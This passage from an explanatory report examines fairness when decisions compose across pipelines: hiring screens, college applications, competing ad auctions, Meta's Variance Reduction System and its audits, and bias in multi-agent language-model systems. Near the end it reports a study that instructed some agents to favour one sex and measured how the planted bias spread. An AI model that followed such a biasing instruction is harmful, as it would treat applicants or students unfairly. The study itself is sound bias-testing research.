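| Fit for the job | 100 | 100 |
| Fit for the job, with a CV that meets the standard | 90 | 60 |
| Share of those CVs that the screen passes | 100% | 100% |
| Share of fit interviewees who get the job | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all fit applicants who get the job | 90% | 60% |

Neither stage makes errors on its own target, so each would pass an audit for equalized odds. The pipeline still hires a third fewer of the fit applicants from B. The CV standard is a worse proxy for fitness in one group than in the other, much as medical cost was for medical need.

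A firm that runs both stages can choose to judge the screen by candidates' fitness for the job, but it never learns how the candidates it rejected would have performed, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An outside company that sells only the screen may not even learn how the successful candidates performed.

Stages can also judge applicants too similarly. Suppose a program shortlists the ten highest-scoring applicants from each of two groups, with scores between 80 and 89 in group A and between 70 and 79 in group B. A manager who values the same qualities as the program will give all five available jobs to members of A, despite the balanced shortlist, while one whose judgments are unrelated to the score will give half the jobs to members of B on average. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) recommends reducing the similarity between human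 and algorithmic judgments.

### When one success is enough

A student applying to several colleges needs only one of them to say yes. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call this an OR of decisions, whereas a filtering pipeline is an AND. If a student has the same chance p at each of k colleges, and the colleges decide independently, the chance of at least one offer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

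If two students are at distance 0.1, individual fairness allows their chances of admission to each college to differ by at most 10 percentage points, so one could have a 20 percent chance at each college and the other 10 percent.

| Applications | 1 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offer for the stronger student | 20% | 36% | 74% | 99% |
| Chance of an offer for the weaker student | 10% | 19% | 47% | 88% |
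| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 17 | 27 | 11 |

The set of colleges is not fair, even though each college is individually fair. The gap eventually closes as the number of applications grows, but Dwork and Ilvento expect real students to apply to perhaps five or ten colleges, which is about where the gap is widest.

They also found a safe case. If a set of colleges is fair as a whole and gives every student at least an even chance of an offer, it stays fair when another fair college joins that also gives everyone at least an even chance. To see why, let x and x′ be the two students' chances of getting no offer so far, and y and y′ their chances of rejection by the new college. The new gap is

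xy − x′y′ = x(y − y′) + y′(x − x′)

Each bracket is at most the distance between the students, and x and y′ are each at most one half, so the gap is at most that distance.

Requiring success at every step (AND) widens gaps between people with high chances. If one student has a 90 percent chance at each of two steps and another has an 80 percent chance, their chances of passing both are 81 and 64 percent. Many students face both OR and AND, because they need at least one college to offer them a place and enough financial aid to take it. Admission depends on academic ability and aid depends on financial need, so even if everyone agreed on which students are similar for each purpose, that would not settle which are similar for the combined outcome.

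OR can also break a group criterion. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, two groups count as equally qualified and have the same average chance of success on a single attempt.

| | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in group B | 75% | 93.75% |
| Stronger half of group A | 100% | 100% |
| Weaker half of group A | 50% | 75% |
| Average for group A | 75% | 87.5% |

Dwork and Ilvento consider the resulting gap a technicality. The second attempt brings every stronger person closer to every weaker person and moves no pair further apart. The decision-maker could keep the averages equal by giving everyone the same chance, but that would discard real information about the members of A.

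This is persuasive if the weaker half of A really is weaker. But those people might have a 50 percent chance because interview software misunderstands their accent. The group averages would then be equal after one attempt despite this fault, but after two attempts a quarter of the people affected would still have nothing, compared with 6 percent of group B. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so an auditor who finds such a gap has to investigate why the individual chances differ.

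The calculation also assumes that the two attempts are independent. If both employers buy the same screening model and give it the same data, a second application may only repeat the first result. In the extreme case, applying again never helps anyone, so the success rate stays at 75 percent in each group.

Repeated attempts do not appear to be independent in practice. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million applications by 3 million people to employers that used the same vendor's algorithms. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for rejection from all ten, which is more than chance would produce.

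### Choosing a fixed number of people

An employer with a fixed number of jobs can't decide about each applicant separately. Suppose a firm with one vacancy interviews people in the order they apply and hires the first who passes. If everyone has a 50 percent chance of passing, the first applicant has a 50 percent chance of getting the job, the second 25 percent and the fifth about 3 percent. The interview is the same for everyone, but Dwork and Ilvento point out that people with friends or relatives at a company tend to hear about vacancies first, so they can apply earlier.

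Order may also matter when the employer has the full list, because a candidate's position on the screen could affect how an HR officer evaluates them. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) examines this risk at a company whose HR officers screened several candidate pools with similar deadlines in the same week.

Dwork and Ilvento solve this by shuffling the applicants, applying an individually fair classifier to each in turn, and stopping when all the places are full. If the list is about to run out, the last few people on it get the remaining places. With some bookkeeping, the method also works for people who arrive one at a time, but the employer has to know in advance how many there will be.

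If the number of applicants is unknown, no method works for every order of arrival. For example, a firm that must hire exactly one person, and must decide on each applicant on the spot, has to hire the first applicant because there might not be another. If an equally good second applicant then arrives, the first had a 100 percent chance of being hired and the second had none, when each should have had 50 percent.

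A quota creates a different conflict. Suppose a college must fill half of its 20 places from group A, which has 10 applicants, while group B has 50 applicants with the same spread of ability. The college has to admit everyone from A but only 20 percent of B, so some applicants from B will have a chance of admission at least 80 percentage points lower than equally able applicants from A. A quota may have nothing to do with correcting a disadvantage. One of Dwork and Ilvento's examples is a college that needs a certain number of students to pay full tuition.

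### Fair at every stage or only at the end

In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) distinguish local from global fairness in a selection pipeline. Local fairness requires a criterion such as demographic parity to hold at every stage, while global fairness requires it only for the final selection. Local fairness guarantees global fairness, because groups that pass each stage at equal rates also pass the whole pipeline at equal rates, but it can force an employer to make poor use of its interviews.

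Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 20 in each group are qualified. CVs show exactly which members of A are qualified but give no information about which members of B are. The employer can interview up to 120 people, will hire 40, and can recognise a qualified person in an interview.

| | Globally fair | Locally fair |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, group A | 20 | 60 |
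| Interviews, group B | 100 | 60 |
| Hired from each group | 20 | 20 |
| Qualified among those hired, group A | 20 | 20 |
| Qualified among those hired, group B | 20 | 12 on average |
| Qualified share of all hired | 100% | 80% |

The price of local fairness is the first percentage in the last row divided by the second, or 1.25. Under local fairness, the employer wastes 40 interviews on members of A whom it already knows to be unqualified, and qualified members of B lose their chance. But the more effective plan has an impact ratio of 0.20 at the interview stage, so an auditor who looked only at that stage would report a serious problem.

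Emelianov and colleagues compared local and global fairness on three standard datasets, which they split artificially into two stages. In some cases, the share of selected people who were qualified was up to 1.6 times as high under the best globally fair plan as under the best locally fair one. In other cases, the groups' pass rates at the first stage differed by up to 60 percentage points under the best globally fair plan.

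Their results also bear on proposals to remove gender from CVs. Local fairness generally lowered the quality of the selection less when the first stage could use group membership, because a selector who knows the groups can pick the strongest people from each. When only the second stage could use it, the globally fair plan came closer to treating the groups alike from the start. In a few cases, local fairness lowered quality a lot and the globally fair plan treated the groups very differently at the first stage.

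To calculate the best plan, the designer has to control every stage and know how applicants' features are distributed, including those that only an interview reveals. The designer also has to know how likely people with each combination of features are to be qualified. No employer knows all of this. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-Stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (Jia et al., 2024) presents a method for learning selection rules from past records instead. On adapted standard datasets, the learned rules improved precision by 11.6 percent and reduced a measure of unfairness by 38 percent compared with the existing policy.

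### Correcting an existing pipeline

An employer that buys its tests from other companies may be unable to change them. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, therefore take the tests and their order as fixed and change only who moves on after each result. They apply the equal opportunity criterion to who reaches a final, expensive interview.

They point out that the cost of interviews alone can lead an employer to exclude an entire group over a small difference in qualification rates. If 51 percent of the people from group A who pass a test are qualified, compared with 50 percent of those from group B, an employer that wants the fewest interviews per hire will interview only members of A.

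Suppose an employer gives a single test to 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and half of each group is qualified. All the qualified applicants from A pass, as do 80 percent of the qualified applicants from B and half of the unqualified applicants from each group. The employer can correct for this difference and give qualified applicants from both groups the same chance in at least two ways.

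| | Interview 80% of those who pass from A and everyone who passes from B | Interview everyone who passes from A and all of B |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 125 | 175 |
| Qualified people interviewed | 80 | 100 |
| Qualified share of interviewees | 64% | 57% |

Blum and colleagues prove that randomly holding back some members of the more successful group, as in the left-hand column, gives the highest possible qualified share under equal opportunity. They call this policy the "opportunity ratio". It achieves equality by turning away ten qualified members of A without helping anyone in B, so it is open to the same objection as equalising cancer treatment by withholding it from women. The other policy gives a real chance to the qualified members of B whom the test missed, but it requires 50 more interviews.

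With several tests, the employer needs to make this correction only once, using each group's overall pass rate. Suppose qualified members of A pass two tests at rates of 90 and 50 percent, and qualified members of B pass them at 60 and 75 percent. In both groups 45 percent reach the interview, so no correction is necessary. Equalising each stage separately would reduce the rates to 60 and 50 percent for both groups, and only 30 percent would reach the interview.

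Blum and colleagues show that requiring equal opportunity at every stage never lowers the highest achievable share of selected people who are qualified, although it can exclude a larger number of qualified people. Emelianov and colleagues found a large loss because their employer has a fixed number of places at each stage, whereas Blum and colleagues assume that an employer can attract more applicants to make up its numbers.

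Requiring equalized odds at every stage can be much more damaging. In one of their examples, 75 percent of qualified people from group A pass the first test and no unqualified ones do, but the second test is a coin toss for everyone in A. For group B, the two tests are reversed. An employer that uses only the informative test for each group will interview 75 percent of the qualified people in both groups and nobody else. This satisfies equalized odds overall, but the only way to satisfy it at each stage is to ignore both tests.

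All these corrections require the employer to know each applicant's group and how often qualified and unqualified members of that group pass each test. To estimate those rates, the employer has to find out whether the people who failed were qualified. The calculation also assumes that, among equally qualified members of a group, passing one test doesn't predict passing the next.

Using group membership in this way may also be unlawful. In an example from Blum and colleagues, every qualified member of group A passes a test, but only half the qualified members of group B do. An employer that must apply one rule to everyone can satisfy equal opportunity only by discarding the test, even though everyone who passes it is qualified.

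### Giving some applicants more tests

An employer might give more tests to applicants from a group whose results are less reliable. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) models tests that each give the wrong answer with a fixed probability, with independent errors. Suppose applicants have to pass two of three tests, and each test is wrong 10 percent of the time for group A and 30 percent of the time for group B. The employer will reject 2.8 percent of the skilled applicants from A and 21.6 percent of those from B, and will hire the same percentages of each group's unskilled applicants.

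Cohen and colleagues prove that when two groups are equally skilled but the tests are noisier for one, giving both groups the same number of tests and the same pass mark can't equalise either error rate. Giving more tests to the group with noisier results would help, but the number needed can be impractical. If the standard is passing a majority of tests, each member of that group would need 21 tests to match the accuracy of three tests for a member of the other group.

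The requirement is milder for numerical scores, where the number of tests should rise in proportion to the variance of the noise. In the earlier example of noisy interview transcripts, the variances were 25 and 100, so averaging four interviews for the noisier group would give the same variance as one interview for the other. A candidate with a true ability of 70 would then have an 84 percent chance of selection in either group. This works only if the errors are unrelated, and software that mistranscribes an accent is likely to make the same mistakes in all four interviews.

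An employer can save effort by testing people one step at a time and rejecting them as soon as they look less promising than a new applicant. Failing the first test then ends an application, and skilled members of B fail it three times as often as skilled members of A. Cohen and colleagues equalise the false negative rates by setting a lower rejection threshold for the group whose tests are noisier. In this example, the employer would keep testing a member of B until their estimated chance of being skilled fell below a third of a new applicant's.

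The employer has to know each person's group and the error rates of the tests, and be able to vary how many tests people take. It can estimate the error rates without learning who is skilled, by measuring how often two tests of the same person disagree. In this example, the tests would disagree 18 percent of the time for group A and 42 percent for group B. But the estimates will be too low if the tests share a flaw that makes them wrong about the same people.

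### When later decisions depend on the rest of the group

Managers often compare the people they have selected with one another. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose two similar candidates, Alice and Bob, have the same chance of being hired. If the company always puts Alice with a more experienced colleague and Bob with a less experienced one, Bob will be promoted if he is hired, but Alice won't be. The hiring is individually fair, and so is the comparison within each team, but two similar people have very different chances of promotion.

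A company could do this to hold minority employees back. It could also do it with good intentions, by making sure every minority employee has a mentor on the team. Audits that examine hiring and promotion separately would miss the problem in both cases.

An audit of the whole pipeline could also miss it if the auditor measures people's chances from the day they apply rather than after they are hired. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 10 percent chance of being hired and are at distance 0.05. Measured from the day they apply, their chances of promotion can differ by up to five percentage points. Because each has only a one in ten chance of being hired, their chances of promotion once hired could then differ by 50 points. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan think the chances after hiring may matter more for promotions and bonuses that come long afterwards. When an interview immediately follows a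 CV screen, the chances from the day of application may be more appropriate.

Their remedy is to choose teams so that similar people have similar chances of ending up with any given set of colleagues. In one method, the company assigns each applicant a probability of getting a yes, with similar probabilities for similar people, and then draws a yes or no at random for each. If enough people get a yes, it picks the team from them at random; otherwise it starts again. Under mild conditions, this keeps the process fair to Alice and Bob under any later scoring rule that would give them similar scores if one took the other's place on a team.

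The company needs an agreed measure of how similar people are, which is as hard to obtain here as for a single classifier. It also has to know how strongly later scores may depend on a person's teammates, and for some scoring policies there is no fair way to choose the team. The company can still change its pay policy when market conditions change, because it doesn't have to fix the scoring rule in advance. But it can't choose the policy in response to who is on the team, for example by switching to equal bonuses because managers dislike the person due to receive the largest one.

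## Models that compete or confer over the same person

People miss out on jobs when employers screen them out, and also when they never see the advertisement. Whether they see it depends partly on what other advertisers want to sell them. On many websites, advertisers bid to show something to a particular person, and the platform's software picks the winner. Each advertiser may use its own model to decide when to bid, so what the person sees depends on several models with different purposes.

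### Two fair advertisers and one slot

Dwork and Ilvento study a page with room for one ad. They apply individual fairness to each purpose separately, comparing people by their qualifications for a job ad and by their shopping needs for a household-goods ad. Two advertisers that each meet this condition on their own can violate it when they compete for the same space.

Take Carla and Dana, who are equally qualified for a job. A job advertiser bids for each of them with a probability of 0.8. A household-goods advertiser bids for Carla with a probability of 0.5, because she has just moved into a new flat, and for Dana with a probability of 0.1. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. If the household-goods advertiser wins whenever both bid, the job ad appears only when that advertiser stays out:

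Carla's chance of seeing the job ad = (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40

Dana's chance of seeing the job ad = (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72

The gap is 32 percentage points, although individual fairness allows none between two equally qualified people. It equals the job advertiser's probability of bidding multiplied by the difference between the other advertiser's two probabilities (0.8 × 0.4). If the job advertiser bid for everyone, the gap would widen to 40 points, because the job ad would reach Carla 50 percent of the time and Dana 90 percent. If it bid as before but the platform settled ties by tossing a coin, the ad would reach Carla 60 percent of the time and Dana 76 percent, a gap of 16 points.

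Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks on which people differ, some bidding rules are fair in isolation but unfair in competition, however the platform breaks ties. This doesn't mean that every pair of advertisers is unfair in competition. Carla and Dana, for example, would have equal chances if the household-goods advertiser wanted them equally.

Dwork and Ilvento also cite empirical evidence of this effect. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied how an ad intended to be gender-neutral can reach men and women unevenly because other advertisers compete harder for some groups' attention.

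### Mothers missing from a balanced total

The job advertiser might notice that its ad reaches fewer women than men and raise its bids for women. Dwork and Ilvento warn that this can even out the totals while still leaving out the women who originally missed the ad.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, and 40 of the women are new mothers. A household-goods advertiser values new mothers highly and outbids everyone else for them. The job ad reaches 60 percent of the men and 60 percent of the other women.

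| | Men reached | Women reached | New mothers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0 of 40 |
| After higher bids for women | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 of 40 |

The higher bids win for women without young children, where competition is weaker, so the ad now reaches all 60 of them. An audit by sex would find equal rates in the second row. Fathers are unaffected because the household-goods advertiser is not bidding for them.

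Checking subgroups would expose the gap if the job advertiser knew who had children. Dwork and Ilvento expect that it usually won't know, because parental status rarely appears in employment data and may be illegal to collect. The household-goods advertiser can legitimately use the same information. Over time, missing the job ads may also hold back mothers' careers.

### Choosing the advertiser first

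Dwork and Ilvento's remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, removes the competition. The platform picks one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every user, and only that advertiser's classifier decides whether to show its ad. If the pick is a fair coin toss between two advertisers, each user's chance of seeing each ad is half what it would be if that advertiser were alone, so users who would have equal chances of seeing a lone advertiser's ad still have equal chances.

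| | Carla | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the job ad under competition | 40% | 72% |
| Sees the job ad after a coin toss | 40% | 40% |
| Slot stays empty under competition | 10% | 18% |
| Slot stays empty after a coin toss | 35% | 55% |

A platform could introduce the method without the advertisers' help or any coordination between them. The main drawback is that fewer people see an ad at all. In this example, Dana loses 32 percentage points and Carla gains nothing.

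The platform could shift that loss by changing the odds. If it drew the job advertiser 90 percent of the time, each woman would have a 72 percent chance of seeing the job ad. The household-goods advertiser would reach Carla 5 percent of the time, down from 50. Individual fairness permits either set of odds, so the platform still has to decide whose losses matter more.

### Auditing ad delivery from outside

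Outside researchers can't see the bids on a large platform, but they can buy ads and observe which groups the ads reach. A skewed audience for a single ad proves little, since more members of one group may have been online or other advertisers may have bid more for one group. Auditors therefore run two ads at the same time, aimed at the same people, and compare their audiences.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, used this method on Meta. They paired each of three for-profit colleges with a public college that also had online courses and fairly open admissions. Meta reports the region of the people who see an ad, but not their race. They therefore used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of Black people from one set of regions and white people from another, so that they could infer race from region.

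Meta showed the ads for the for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users. With neutral images, the difference was statistically significant in two of the three pairs, and it grew with realistic ads. For-profit colleges have historically recruited Black students more heavily, and the researchers suspect that Meta's software learned this pattern from past behaviour. This is a concern because such colleges can leave graduates worse off financially. An auditor therefore has to know whether an ad offers a benefit or a risk, since seeing more ads is not always an advantage.

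### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Earlier audits had found uneven delivery of housing and job ads even when the advertiser chose a balanced audience. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination in 2019, and the Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022. The two sides had already negotiated a settlement, which a court approved on 27 June. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to change how its software delivers housing ads and to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum then available according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

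The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). The system compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. For both groups, it counts impressions, the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen.

For each group, the eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, from every advertiser. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the ad in question. Then

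variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose an ad's eligible audience consists of 500 men who each saw 300 ads last month and 500 women who each saw 200. The eligible ratios are 60 percent for men and 40 percent for women. If men receive 75 percent of the ad's impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15), or 15 percent, which is the share of impressions that would have to move from men to women.

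This is close to demographic parity, since the formula does not depend on who is looking for a home. However, the baseline reflects how much advertising each group already sees. In this example, an ad could have zero variance while giving 60 percent of its impressions to men, even though half the eligible people are women.

VRS calculates variance separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for race, which Meta estimates with BISG. The Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, national origin and families with children. An ad could fail to reach mothers, as in Dwork and Ilvento's example, without any variance appearing in VRS.

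The two sides then agreed how many housing ads had to stay under two limits, 5 and 10 percent variance. Meta reported its results every four months to Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for May to August 2024:

| Share of ads within the limit | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
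|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so the match mostly confirms the arithmetic. Guidehouse also tested the method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the minimum probability BISG required to assign someone to a race. Guidehouse considered Meta's threshold of 50 percent reasonable.

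### Adjusting the bids

Meta's auction ranks the ads competing for a person by their total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta choose the bids. A person whose group has rarely clicked on housing ads may get a low estimate, and housing ads will then tend to lose to other ads.

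VRS multiplies the bid by a factor that it can raise or lower. For example, a housing ad with a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02 has a total value of 0.12 and loses to a rival worth 0.15. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the housing ad's total rises to 0.17 and it wins. VRS fits Dwork and Ilvento's theorem well because it measures what happens after the competition and adjusts the ad's chances accordingly.

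According to Meta (2023), the controller receives the latest measurements for the whole audience, with random noise added to protect privacy, and limited information about the person who might see the ad. It is not given any individual's sex or race. Meta trained it on past data, using reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error), to find the adjustments that reduce variance. The controller can only work if the information about each person is related to sex or race, so VRS relies on the same kind of proxies that can make a model discriminate.

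Meta acknowledged that the system has little chance to correct itself on ads with few impressions and that its measurements are delayed. Meta also noted that the system has to reduce variance for sex and race at the same time, and these goals may conflict. It listed the choice of baseline as a question for further discussion.

### Paired campaigns with and without the system

In 2025, Imana and colleagues published the first independent tests of VRS on real ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta rejects undeclared housing ads, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each audience list contained 30,000 people from North Carolina, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Six ads, two attributes (race and sex) and three audiences for each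 made 36 pairs. They spent $20 on each ad over 24 hours.

Variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs without VRS. With VRS, it fell below 10 percent in every pair and below 5 percent in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS.

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with VRS. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to the estimate because it was their own average. But an ad for a hair product that would otherwise reach more Black users and a golf ad that would otherwise reach more white users reached similar audiences with VRS, which is hard to explain unless VRS was working.

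VRS affected delivery of the same hair product ad differently depending on the ad's declared category. Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, without publishing targets for them. Black users received 60 to 65 percent of the impressions without VRS, about 43 to 44 percent when the researchers declared the ad as housing, and 55 to 60 percent when they declared it as employment or credit. This evidence comes from one ad on three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker than the housing version.

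On average, VRS also reduced the number of people each ad reached for the same money by 9.82 percent and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02 percent. Advertisers paid for this correction but could not see it, because Meta reports neither the bids nor the adjustments. The two versions of each ad ran on different random audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers may have affected the results for individual pairs.

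### Impressions, people and levelling down

Counting impressions can conceal how many people had a chance to respond. If an ad appears once to each of 1,000 men and 20 times to each of 50 women, each sex receives 1,000 impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50 percent for each sex, the variance is zero, though the ad reached 20 times as many men as women. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached instead.

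The settlement also gave every ad above the minimum size the same weight. It allowed Meta to exceed the 10 percent limit for race on any 19 percent of these ads. Imana and colleagues found that, among about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did so, but a target for each size of ad would remove the doubt.

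The targets allowed levelling down, in which one group loses and nobody gains, as in the earlier cancer example. In four of six paired tests of the hair product ad, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In another test, the number reached fell sharply in one group without a corresponding gain in the other.

This is weaker evidence about housing than it may appear, because the hair product ad had favoured Black women and VRS corrected it by moving impressions towards white users and men. The tests don't establish whether Black users would gain or lose if VRS corrected a housing ad that favoured white users. They do show that a system can meet a variance target while fewer people in every group see the ad.

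Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler approach, dividing the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In another 36 experiments, they compared this with a single $20 campaign using VRS. Splitting the budget reached more Black people, white people, men and women in the vast majority of comparisons, at a lower cost per person. The extra cost of VRS therefore came from Meta's design, not from the settlement's goal.

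Budget-splitting, like RandomizeThenClassify, sets something aside before the competition starts, in this case money. The same amount buys fewer impressions in a group that other advertisers want, so equal budgets do not guarantee equal delivery. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, and Meta would have to rely on estimates to split a budget by race for them. A separate budget for women could also go entirely to the women who are cheapest to reach, which would again leave out the mothers.

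### Whether the system is still in force

The settlement had a four-year term, and the Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties agreed to an extension, the settlement has not required Meta to run VRS or report on it since then. The latest compliance report on the department's case page covers May to August 2024, but the department last updated that page in January 2025.

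It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system voluntarily. A Meta page about rejected housing, employment and financial ads was still online in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to web pages. But advertisers also have to declare such ads for other reasons, including limits on targeting, so the page does not show whether the system is still running. Someone could find out by repeating the paired campaigns, which require only an ordinary advertiser's account.

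### Language models that discuss a case

Several language models can also work together in a multi-agent system, where they discuss a case and settle on a joint answer. This answer is often more accurate than one model's answer. A bank might use such a system to assess credit applications after testing each model separately for bias.

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested 20 systems of three models each, drawn from ten models by five developers. Twelve systems predicted whether people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000, and eight predicted credit risk for customers of a German bank. In one format, each model could see what the others had said so far. In the other, the models wrote separate drafts, then revised them after reading the others' drafts. Discussion continued until all three models agreed.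 If they still disagreed after five rounds, the last model's answer counted.

The researchers measured bias in several ways. The table gives the gap in accuracy between men and women for three of the systems on the income data.

| Members | Each member alone | Open discussion | Drafts, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
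| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first system was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased. A bank that averaged the members' scores would have misjudged how biased each system was.

A group of models can have a larger gap than its members even without any discussion. As with the two credit bureaus, the result depends on whether the members' mistakes overlap. Suppose three models are each right about 80 percent of men and 90 percent of women, and the group decides by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the gap narrows from 10 points to 7.6. If they all make the same mistakes about men but independent mistakes about women, the gap widens to 17.2 points. Madigan and colleagues compared each group with its individual members,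 so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from persuasion rather than pooling answers.

The changes in the table are also small for the amount of data. The income test used 488 records. If a third of them described women, three or four different answers about women would be enough to move the gap from 0.115 to 0.133 or 0.136. The spread across all the systems is stronger evidence. For the income data, each gap changed by the following percentages compared with a member working alone:

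| Gap between men and women | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3% | +38% | +129% |
| True positive rate | −80% | +63% | +127% |
| Positive predictive value | +6% | +418% | +921% |

The credit data showed a similar pattern. The median change in the accuracy gap was a fall of 8 percent, and the 99th percentile was a rise of 131 percent. Madigan and colleagues conclude that discussion usually reduces bias slightly and occasionally increases it a lot. That describes the accuracy gap well, but discussion typically removed most of the gap in true positive rates and slightly widened the gap in positive predictive values.

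The most extreme figures can mislead. With 12 systems of three models each, the 99th percentile depends on one or two comparisons. Percentages also exaggerate changes from a small base. A gap that grows from 0.01 to 0.10 has increased by 900 percent but may still be modest.

Accuracy is an awkward measure of fairness. If 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women earned more than $50,000, a program that predicted nobody did would be right about 70 percent of men and 90 percent of women. Its accuracy gap would be 0.20 even though it treated everyone alike.

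The datasets limit what a bank can learn from these results. The tests used only 763 records from the German credit data, published in 1994, and 488 from the Adult data, published in 1996. Both datasets are so widely available that the language models may have been trained on them. Predicting someone's income is also a different task from deciding whether to lend to them. Madigan and colleagues acknowledge that two datasets are few and call for better public benchmarks. Their advice to test the whole group of models as well as its members doesn't depend on the exact size of the effects.

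### Bias that passes from one agent to another

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instructed some of the models in a system to favour one sex in borderline cases, to see how far the bias would spread. They compared the results with those of the same system without the instruction. The models predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, using records of 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese from a dataset published in 2008.

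The measure adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. For example, if the instruction lowers women's predicted failure rate from 30 to 20 percent and raises men's from 30 to 35 percent, the shift is 0.15. A shift of zero means the instruction did not change the difference between the two groups' rates.

The largest system had three language models and one conventional statistical model. An explainer summarised patterns in the data, and a predictor used the summary to judge each student. If the predictor and the statistical model agreed, the system accepted their answer. If they disagreed, a judge decided. The table gives the shifts for the mathematics students when Wu and colleagues instructed one or all of the language models to favour women.

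| Language model | Predictor only | Explainer only | Judge only | Sum of the three | All instructed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.077 | 0.103 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

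Wu and colleagues report that the joint bias can exceed the sum of the separate effects. In this system, that happened with only two of the five language models, and with GPT-5.4 the excess was about as large as the uncertainty in the figures. With the other three, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. The system's design suggests why the joint effect exceeded the sum with Gemini. The judge acts only when the predictor and the statistical model disagree, so it has few cases to influence if it alone is biased. A biased predictor disagrees with the statistical model more often and sends the judge more cases. A developer who tested the judge alone would have measured a shift of 0.008 and probably considered it harmless.

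When only the predictor was biased, the average shift was 74 percent smaller with the statistical model than in a system with just an explainer and a predictor. This protection weakened when every language model had the same instruction, as could happen if a company built them all from one flawed template.

The effect also depended on which sex the instruction favoured. With a single language model, an instruction to favour women among the mathematics students produced an average shift of 0.246, compared with 0.095 for an instruction to favour men. For the students of Portuguese, favouring men had the larger effect. In both courses, the larger shift came from favouring the sex that already passed more often, so a developer who tested only one course could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which bias affects the models less.

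## People who act on the score

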